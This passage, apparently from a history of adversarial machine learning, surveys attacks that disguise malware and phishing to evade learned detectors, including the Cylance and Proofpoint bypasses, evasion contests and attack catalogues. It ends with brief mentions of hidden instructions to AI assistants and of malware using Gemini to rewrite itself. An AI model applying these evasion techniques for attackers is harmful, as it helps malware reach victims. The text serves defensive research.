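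Appending bytes to malware works against MalConv because the model keeps only each filter's highest value, wherever in the file it occurs. Suppose that one filter responds to something typical of harmless programs, and its highest value in a piece of malware is 0.2. If the attacker appends a window of bytes that gives this filter a value of 0.9, MalConv uses 0.9 instead. Material after the end of the program therefore counts as much as the program's own code.

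Suciu and colleagues also changed the unused gaps that compilers leave between sections of a program. Changing about 1,100 bytes there got 28% of the malware past the largest network, somewhat more than appending a similar number did. They suggest that the altered bytes have more effect because they share a window with the real content around them.

Almost none of these adversarial programs transferred between networks. Of those that fooled either the EMBER-trained network or the largest one, at most 2 in 400 also fooled the other. An attacker who had only a surrogate model would almost always have failed with these examples, although the team did not test whether stronger, multi-step attacks transfer better.

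### What MalConv had learned

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, asked which bytes the network relied on. They used a method called integrated gradients, which compares an input x with a neutral baseline x′ and gives feature i the share

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x]

where f is the network's score. The shares add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. For the toy spam filter, with an empty message as the baseline, each word's share is simply its weight. For MalConv, Demetrio and colleagues used an empty file. A file full of zeros would not have been neutral, because the network gave it a 20% probability of being malware.

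In the malicious program that the paper examines in detail, the header, which tells Windows how to load a program, influenced MalConv's verdict more than the sections containing code and data. Some of the influential bytes were in a part of the header that Windows no longer reads and that is nearly the same in every program. The paper's summary says that MalConv learns nothing meaningful from code and data. This is an overstatement, since the team's own analysis also attributes a large share of the influence to the code section.

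Raff and colleagues had earlier taken a more favorable view of MalConv's use of the header. They counted 58% to 61% of the windows it used as being in the header, and considered this a healthy variety because the older byte-sequence method had relied on the header almost entirely. Demetrio's team roughly agreed on the facts, but also showed that an attacker can exploit MalConv's reliance on the header.

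Demetrio and colleagues changed only 58 bytes per program, all of which Windows ignores, and chose the new values using the rule of Kolosnjaji and colleagues. Of 60 malicious programs, 52 evaded the MalConv model released with EMBER. Suciu's attack had evaded the same model 33% of the time with 10,000 bytes at the end of the file. Changing 58 well-placed bytes was clearly more effective, although the comparison favours Demetrio's attack because it took many steps and Suciu's took only one.

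Demetrio and colleagues point out that the attack would not fool a human expert, because anyone can replace the altered part of the header with a standard one. A detector could do the same before classifying a file, so the attack fails the requirement in Pierazzi's scheme that changes survive routine processing. It is stronger evidence about what the network had learned than about the danger to a well-designed product.

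### A program that learns to disguise malware

These attacks all need a gradient and the network's weights. EMBER's decision trees, like PDFrate's, have no gradient. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues had already tried an attack that needs neither gradients nor weights in *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (2017), and they extended it in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

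Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it for good results. The agent here received a piece of malware and could make up to ten changes to it, such as renaming a section, adding an unused one or packing the file. If a detector classified the file as harmless after a change, the agent received a reward of 10 and the round ended; otherwise it received nothing. Over 50,000 changes, the agent learned to estimate from a file's features which change was most likely to lead to a reward. It could then apply what it had learned to malware it had never seen, unlike the evolutionary search that evaded PDFrate and Hidost.

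The target was a set of boosted decision trees, similar to EMBER's but trained on 100,000 files. Anderson and colleagues tested the agent on 200 new files from each of four groups of malware and compared it with a program that picked its changes at random.

| Malware | Evasion by the trained agent | Evasion by random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
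| Virut, a virus | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, an advertising program | 19% | 18% |

One percentage point of 200 files is two files, so chance could explain any of these differences. The first version had done about as well, with 16% for the agent and 13% for random changes. But the agent needed fewer changes when it succeeded. For three of the four groups, both programs succeeded mostly by packing the file, so the detector's main weakness was easy to find without learning.

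The agent also had an advantage, because it received practically the same features of each file as the detector. Anderson and colleagues had assumed that their changes would not break the malware and, unlike Xu's team with PDFs, did not test every variant in a sandbox. When they later ran ten of the variants that had evaded the detector, only eight executed properly. Malware often uses the file format in irregular ways, which the editing tool could not handle.

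The low rates still deserve attention because the attacker knew nothing about the detector's design and saw only its verdict, "harmless" or "malicious". In the slides for their 2017 talk, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues advised companies to attack their own models in this way and to avoid revealing a score, because a score makes stronger attacks possible.

### Fewer bytes or fewer queries

Demetrio's group developed a stronger attack, GAMMA, in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), which appeared in a journal in 2021. GAMMA uses a genetic search, as Xu's team had done with PDFs. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, it only adds new sections and padding. Neither changes the original code, so the attacker doesn't have to test the malware in a sandbox after every step.

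A search that could add as much as it liked might bury the malware in megabytes of other material. GAMMA therefore minimises

f(x′) + λ × (amount of content added), with at most T queries

where f(x′) is the detector's malware score for the altered program x′, and λ sets the price of each added byte. Suppose that adding 200 kilobytes lowers the score to 0.40, and adding 50 lowers it to 0.45. With a price of 0.001 per kilobyte, the totals are 0.60 and 0.50, so the search prefers the smaller addition. With a price of zero, it would prefer the larger one.

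The attacker must therefore trade the size of the file against the number of queries. A large addition is easy to find, but trimming it to the few pieces that matter takes more rounds of queries to the detector. Someone attacking an online service, which might notice the queries, would accept a bigger file, while an attacker with his own copy of the detector could search longer for a smaller one. GAMMA needs no gradient, so the researchers could use it against both MalConv and EMBER's decision trees.

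### What a VirusTotal result means

MalConv and the EMBER model are research models, so attacks on them don't show how commercial products would fare. To test those products, researchers often use VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through dozens of antivirus scanners and reports how many flag it. Anderson and colleagues uploaded malware that they had altered to fool only their own decision trees. The table gives the median number of detections out of 65 scanners.

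| Malware | Before and after the agent's changes | Before and after random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 54 → 26 | 54 → 16 |
| Ransomware | 52.5 → 16.5 | 44.5 → 9.5 |
| Virut | 57 → 25 | 56.5 → 20 |
| BrowseFox | 49 → 18 | 49 → 21 |

These drops are much larger than the evasion rates on the decision trees would suggest. But random changes worked about as well as the agent's, so the drops are only weak evidence that adversarial examples transfer from one learned model to another. Many scanners also use signatures, and almost any change to a file may stop a signature from matching. VirusTotal reports whether a scanner flagged a file, but not which of its methods failed. Some altered files may also have stopped working, and failing to flag a file that no longer works is a minor error.

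Anderson and colleagues warn that VirusTotal does not run the vendors' full products. Kaspersky, for example, describes using separate models for files, for their behaviour in a sandbox and for events on the computer. A program that gets past the file model may still be detected when it runs. A VirusTotal count can show how many scans an altered file passes without being run, but not that the file would infect a customer's computer. Better evidence comes from tests on a single installed product, such as the 2019 attack on Cylance's antivirus program.

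### Retraining on altered programs

Anderson and colleagues tested adversarial training on ransomware. They retrained the detector on its original data plus 1,543 evasive variants found while training the agent, and then had the same agent attack the new detector. The agent's success rate fell from 12% to 8% of the test files, a difference of about eight files. They did not retrain the agent against the new detector, so it could not learn that detector's weaknesses.

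They also found a reason to distrust the improvement from retraining. Their editing tool left traces in every file it changed, including unusual section names, which the detector used to classify files. Retraining may have taught the detector to recognise the tool, much as AlexNet had learned to recognise the generator of fooling images. They warned that a company retraining its detector this way could in effect poison its own training data, since harmless programs edited with the same tool would also look suspicious to the detector.

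*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) proposes a method for training detectors to resist attackers who can only add features. It represents each program as a list of the functions it imports, which avoids the difficulty of producing thousands of working programs. However, later experiments on PDF detectors showed that training on altered lists can protect poorly against real files.

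### Detectors that ignore reassuring content

Most of the attacks in this section add content to a program without changing the rest. A designer can rule them out by building a classifier whose malware score never falls when someone adds content. In the toy spam filter, this would mean setting the weights of "campus" and "university" to zero and counting only suspicious words.

The same idea can be applied to MalConv. An additional window can raise a filter's highest value but cannot lower it, apart from minor effects of the padding it replaces. If the later layers are built so that a higher value can never lower the malware score, a program that the network already flags will stay flagged no matter what, or how much, the attacker appends. Certified defences give the same kind of guarantee.

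The drawback is that the detector can't use any evidence that a file is harmless. In Raff and colleagues' analysis of 224 programs, MalConv treated 26,232 windows as signs of malware and 19,290 as signs of a harmless program, which suggests that about 42% of the evidence it used would be lost. Without that evidence, a detector has more trouble recognizing an unusual but legitimate program as harmless, so it must either raise more false alarms or set a higher threshold and miss more malware.

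The guarantee also covers only additions, so it does not apply to the 58 header bytes that Demetrio's team replaced, or to packing, the change the agent used most. It would not cover an attack by Lucas and colleagues, described in the 2021 survey, that rearranges a program's instructions without altering what they do.

### A vote among parts of the file

Smoothing protects against changes as well as additions, as long as they are confined to a small part of the file. The detector classifies many parts separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose it divides its input into 101 blocks and classifies 70 as malware and 31 as harmless. An attacker who controls 19 blocks can reverse at most 19 votes, whatever bytes he chooses, so "malware" still wins by 51 to 50. He needs a twentieth block to change the result.

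This guarantee is useful only if the separate votes are reasonably accurate, and most of a malicious program looks like any other program. While designing MalConv, Raff and colleagues had trained networks on random pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes, which would have saved a lot of memory. The networks reached up to 95% accuracy but often only 65% to 80% on new data, compared with about 90% for MalConv. Averaging the answers for several pieces of a file did not help. These networks were not meant as a defence, and a design made for voting might do better, but the results suggest a substantial loss of accuracy. An attacker can also change nearly every block at once by packing the whole program.

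### Newer detectors and an old target

*Bytes to Threats* traces the move in raw-byte detectors from networks like MalConv to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Researchers have also applied byte-reading networks to PDF files, which removes the need to parse them.

The benchmarks have changed more slowly. *EMBER2024* (2025) offers a new dataset under the EMBER name, but *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), which evaluates both evasion and poisoning, still uses a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 data. A common target makes attacks easier to compare, but this classifier does not represent a current product well. Both malware and ordinary software have changed in the eight years since, and a detector that old would make more mistakes even if nobody tried to fool it.

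## A commercial antivirus product, 2019, and the evidence of attacks in practice

The VirusTotal tests on altered Windows malware did not show whether anyone could fool the learned model inside an installed antivirus product. In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, reported that it had fooled the model in CylancePROTECT, which relied on machine learning more heavily than most competing products. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance claimed that its engine could detect malicious files two years before their authors created them. BlackBerry had bought Cylance that year for $1.4 billion.

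### A bias towards one game

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, studied the model that came with a copy of the antivirus product they had bought. They said they were not experts in artificial intelligence. They had full knowledge of the classifier, as in a white-box attack, but never computed a gradient.

The model turned each program into about 7,000 features and passed them through a small neural network, which scored the program from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). This scale ran in the opposite direction from the toy spam filter's. A second mechanism could overrule the network. It held a list of a few dozen program families and gave a fixed verdict to any file that closely resembled one of them. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added the list to correct the network's mistakes.

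One entry on the list was a popular online game. To pass as the game under this second mechanism, malware would have had to match it in thousands of features, which the researchers considered hopeless. However, they suspected that Cylance had also retrained the network to classify the game as harmless, and that this had biased it in favour of any file with similar features. Many of those features depended on the readable text in a file, which need not affect what a program does. Malware containing text typical of the game did score as harmless. This confirmed the bias but not the researchers' explanation for it, and they later found that other games worked just as well.

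The score for Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, rose from −852 to +999. Vice gives slightly different figures for it and reports that the score for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to +545. The table shows the results of the larger tests.

| Who tested | Files | Share that passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight, most common malware of May 2019 | 10 | 100% |
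| Skylight, malware from online collections | 384 | About 84% |
| Skylight, same collection, stronger version of the attack | 384 | 88.54% |
| Cylance, internal tests | Not published | 50% |

The third row corresponds to 340 files. Cylance's lower figure comes from a note by the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, and the note gives no reason for the difference. Skylight's evidence is stronger than a VirusTotal count because it also ran some of its altered files on virtual machines protected by the product, and nothing stopped them.

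This is the weakness that spammers exploited with good words. The same text worked for nearly every file, as with the word lists used against the Hotmail filters. Malware authors had an advantage over spammers, because a recipient may notice unrelated words at the end of an e-mail, but hardly anyone reads the text inside a program.

Cylance had good reason to trust the game, because its product had apparently been raising false alarms on it. Ashkenazy told Vice that retraining the model without bringing those false alarms back could not be simple. A detector whose malware score never falls when someone adds content to a file would have resisted this attack, but it could not have learned to treat the game's content as a sign that a file is safe.

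Ashkenazy called the bypass a "world-first" for a security company's learned model. That qualification matters because Šrndić and Laskov had fooled PDFrate, a public website rather than a commercial product, five years earlier.

### What Cylance changed

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without warning Cylance. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the researchers did not regard the bypass as a software vulnerability, and that the project took about a week, including the write-up. They chose Cylance's product because it relied mainly on machine learning and was easy to obtain.

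BlackBerry (2019) first confirmed the problem and promised a fix within days. On 21 July BlackBerry denied that the bypass was universal, since it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. It announced three changes:

- The parser, which extracts the features from a file, now checks for signs of manipulation.
- The model now detects when certain features carry disproportionate weight.
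- Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The second change has the same aim as the even weights researchers had proposed for spam filters and Android detectors. The third carries a risk, because removing features usually made evasion easier in the Android experiments of Grosse and colleagues.

CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) predicted that the patch would stop the published attack and make similar ones take more work. But CERT judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", because similar neural networks had been fooled in face recognition and other fields. CERT said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception harder, but the attacks on MalConv and on boosted decision trees had already provided some, which supports CERT's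 pessimism. It recommended that vendors keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product already used them, but that the learned model took precedence.

BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to attack the updated version. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs altered several families of malware with Skylight's technique and others, and that the product detected every variation. The announcement doesn't give the number of files tested. Skylight wrote on 7 September that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Both reports can be true, because SE Labs tested the business edition, which Skylight could no longer access.

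### Copying an e-mail filter from its scores

Later in 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security showed that an attacker could do much the same without having the model. They studied Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter that wrote its scores into the headers of the e-mails it processed, where any recipient could read them. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published the code they had used to build a "copy-cat model" from these scores.

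PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a record kept by the research organisation MITRE, describes the steps. The researchers collected e-mails with their scores and chose the score that best reflected the filter's overall judgement, which ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer mail. They then trained a surrogate, a neural network that predicted this score from the words in a message, which they could query as often as they liked without Proofpoint noticing. They found that "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised a message's score in the surrogate, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. They used this knowledge to write malicious e-mails that received good scores from the real filter.

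The words are as odd as the "Berkshire" and "Marriott" that Graham-Cumming had found fifteen years earlier, and the attack is a more efficient version of his. He could learn only whether each test message arrived, while Proofpoint's filter supplied a score between 1 and 999 with ordinary mail, which gave the researchers far more information. The record does not include a success rate, so it is unclear how much better than chance their e-mails did.

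Unlike the attack on Cylance, this case received an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) states that the flaw affected versions up to 8 September 2019 and files it under "incorrect comparison", a category meant for ordinary programming errors. The category fits poorly, because the problem was that the filter published too much information, not that it compared anything incorrectly. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry in a Spanish government catalogue, rates the flaw's severity as 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. That seems fair, since the leak only helps an attacker write a message more likely to get past the filter and does not by itself give him access to anything.

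### Contests in evasion

Three weeks after Skylight's announcement, security companies invited the public to try something similar on research models. The idea came from Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, who had helped create EMBER and the program that learned to disguise malware. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, he proposed it to one of the firm's antivirus testers after a talk. GlobeNewswire's *Endgame, MRG Effitas and VMRay Partner on Machine Learning Static Evasion Contest* (2019) announced the launch on 9 August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

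Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes a contest in which participants received fifty malicious Windows programs and the full code and weights of three open-source detectors. They had to alter the programs so that the detectors classified them as harmless but the programs still worked. They earned one point each time a program evaded a detector, for a maximum of 150.

Jakub Debski, an executive at the antivirus company ESET, scored 133. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* called this a top score, but a provisional one, because the test system had had technical problems. The summary of the organisers' talk, Hacktivity's *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020), says it was "not that hard" to find one general method that defeated all three detectors. Contestants had packed the programs, added sections or put extra data at the end.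 Earlier research had tried the same kinds of change, which do not require a gradient, although the rules gave everyone the means to compute one.

The 2020 contest gave attackers a reason to limit their queries. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, the contestant with the most evasions still won, but ties went to whoever had queried the detectors least. Contestants became cautious and submitted files much more slowly. This is closer to the position of a criminal who attacks an online service and wants to go unnoticed.

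That year also had a track for defenders, who submitted their own detectors for the contestants to attack. *PEberus* won it. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes it as a combination of three defences:

- It narrows the gap between what a detector reads in a file and what Windows actually uses when it runs the program, so that idle additions count for less.
- It combines several kinds of classifier, so that a change that fools one may not fool the others.
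- It keeps a memory of earlier files. An attacker who submits one variant after another gives himself away, because the variants resemble each other.

PEberus resisted a variety of attacks from independent contestants. Its third defence, a memory of files it has already seen, is the most interesting because nearly all the detectors in the earlier cases judged each file in isolation. This memory doesn't protect against an attacker who experiments on his own copy of the detector, as Skylight did.

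PEberus's win shows that it did better than the other entries under the contest's rules, but it doesn't show how often PEberus would raise false alarms on the variety of software in real use. A third contest followed in 2021. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* says that this contest added filters for phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords or money.

### Catalogues of attacks

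By 2020 companies wanted a common record of such cases. That October, Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of the steps in an attack on a learning system and the techniques available at each step. The matrix is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary computer attacks, which many security teams already used. Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia lists IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and Airbus among their partners, and notes that the matrix became ATLAS the following year.

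In *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft promised a framework "grounded in real attacks". It also observed that attackers steal a model in order to evade it afterwards, as Pearce and Landers had done, rather than for its own sake. The first *Case Studies Page* listed eleven cases, including Cylance and Proofpoint, and said that such attacks were "being seen in-the-wild".

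The list supports that statement less strongly than the wording suggests. Several of the eleven cases were tests by researchers or by the companies' own staff, such as an attack by MITRE on face identification and two by Microsoft on its own systems. ATLAS now labels each case either an "exercise" or an "incident". Both the Proofpoint attack and the one in PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* count as exercises.

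The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) also grades every technique as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or, if real attackers have used it, "Realized". "Evade AI Model" is graded "Realized", but it includes deepfakes, such as a synthetic face that gets a criminal past an identity check, so the grade doesn't prove that real attackers have disguised malware the way Skylight did. "Adversarial AI Attacks", which covers attackers who develop their own attack algorithms, is graded only "Demonstrated".

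The US standards institute NIST took a different approach in its 2025 taxonomy, the source of several definitions at the start of this history. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of learning they target, much as Barreno and colleagues had done in 2006. It treats evasion and poisoning of classifiers separately from attacks on systems that generate text or images. Designers can use such a taxonomy to learn which attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

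### Whether criminals use these methods

Some researchers in the field doubted early on that attacks using changes too small to see had much to do with security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues looked for a realistic situation in which an attacker would be limited to such changes, and found no convincing one. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it. The paper recommends that researchers state an attacker's abilities and goals before proposing a defence.

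This objection is strong against much of the work on image networks, but weaker against the attacks on spam filters and malware detectors. Spam filters face real attackers, and in papers on malware the altered file usually had to still work but did not have to look the same. It is less clear whether malware authors need the mathematics.

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews with 28 organisations. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. The organisations worried most about poisoning. The interviews are good evidence that companies were unprepared, but they do not show how often the companies were attacked. A company without tools for detecting such attacks could not reliably report them anyway.

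*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, comes closest to direct evidence. The researchers came from both universities and security companies, and included Pierazzi and the founder of the evasion contest. They examined phishing pages that had given a commercial detector trouble. The detector compared the appearance of web pages with that of well-known brands, and the phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched the logos, or left them out. Such changes take little effort and are easy to see, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone had calculated them. They concluded that real attackers use simple tactics because they work, and that researchers should include the attacker's costs in their models, as Dalvi and colleagues had done for spam in 2004.

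PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reproduces an ATLAS record of what appears to be the same case, labelled there as an "incident" with an unknown attacker. By Goodfellow's broad definition, a page with a deliberately blurred logo is an adversarial example, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. Criminals do alter inputs to deceive learned classifiers, but the evidence does not show them using the algorithms described in most of the literature.

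In a larger case that follows the same pattern, Microsoft (2026) noticed phishing e-mails that offered business loans and had invisible characters inside words such as "funding". A person could still read the word, but a program that looked for those seven letters in a row would not find them. Graham-Cumming had described the same kind of trick in 2003. The particular characters were new to phishing and had become known through research on hiding instructions to AI assistants in invisible text, but these e-mails contained no hidden instructions.

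Microsoft counted about 21,000 messages with such characters on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, then fell gradually until the middle of May, when the phishers largely stopped using the technique, although the broader campaign continued.

Microsoft suggests that the phishers were mainly targeting learned filters. These filters often split text into familiar pieces before classifying it, and an invisible character can turn one familiar piece into two harmless pieces and an odd one. This explanation is plausible, but Microsoft reports no test of it. Its other protections, including sender reputation and a learned classifier, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service through which the phishers sent their mail, reported that its own filters gave the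 same result with or without the characters. The characters also helped the defenders because honest mail hardly ever contains them, as Graham had earlier found with "V1agra".

The case therefore documents a very large attempt to deceive a learned filter, but not a successful one. Even so, if 1% of the messages on the busiest day evaded the filter, that would be about 23,700 e-mails, which may be enough for a sender with such low costs.

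Malware that uses language models is a separate subject from attacks on classifiers, although the two are easily confused. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. Google judged that it was still under development and could not yet break into a victim's computer. Polymorphic worms had changed their code for the same purpose two decades earlier. The rewritten code might also fool a learned detector, but only by luck, because Google did not describe PROMPTFLUX as measuring a detector's response and using it to improve the code. The same report covers malware in actual use that queries a language model for commands to help it steal files, not to evade a classifier.

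McAfee's *AI Wrote This Malware* is even less direct evidence of attacks on classifiers. It describes 443 malicious archives found in January 2026, in a campaign whose code was partly written by AI. Using AI makes malware easier to produce, but the report doesn't show whether detectors misclassify it.

These reports may understate the danger, because a successful evasion raises no alarm. Defenders find the attempts that failed or that somebody noticed later. A criminal who buys an antivirus product and alters a file until it passes is carrying out a black-box attack, even if he doesn't know the term, and he leaves no trace at the vendor. A lack of reported attacks therefore doesn't prove that classifiers are safe, but we can't infer from this how common such attacks are.

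The more elaborate possibilities remain speculative. Ashkenazy suspected that products from Endgame and Deep Instinct had weaknesses like Cylance's, but he had not tested them. EvadeML made random changes to PDFs, but a language model could instead propose changes to a piece of malware while a copy of the detector scored each one. The parts for such a system exist, but PROMPTFLUX, as Google described it, had only the language model.
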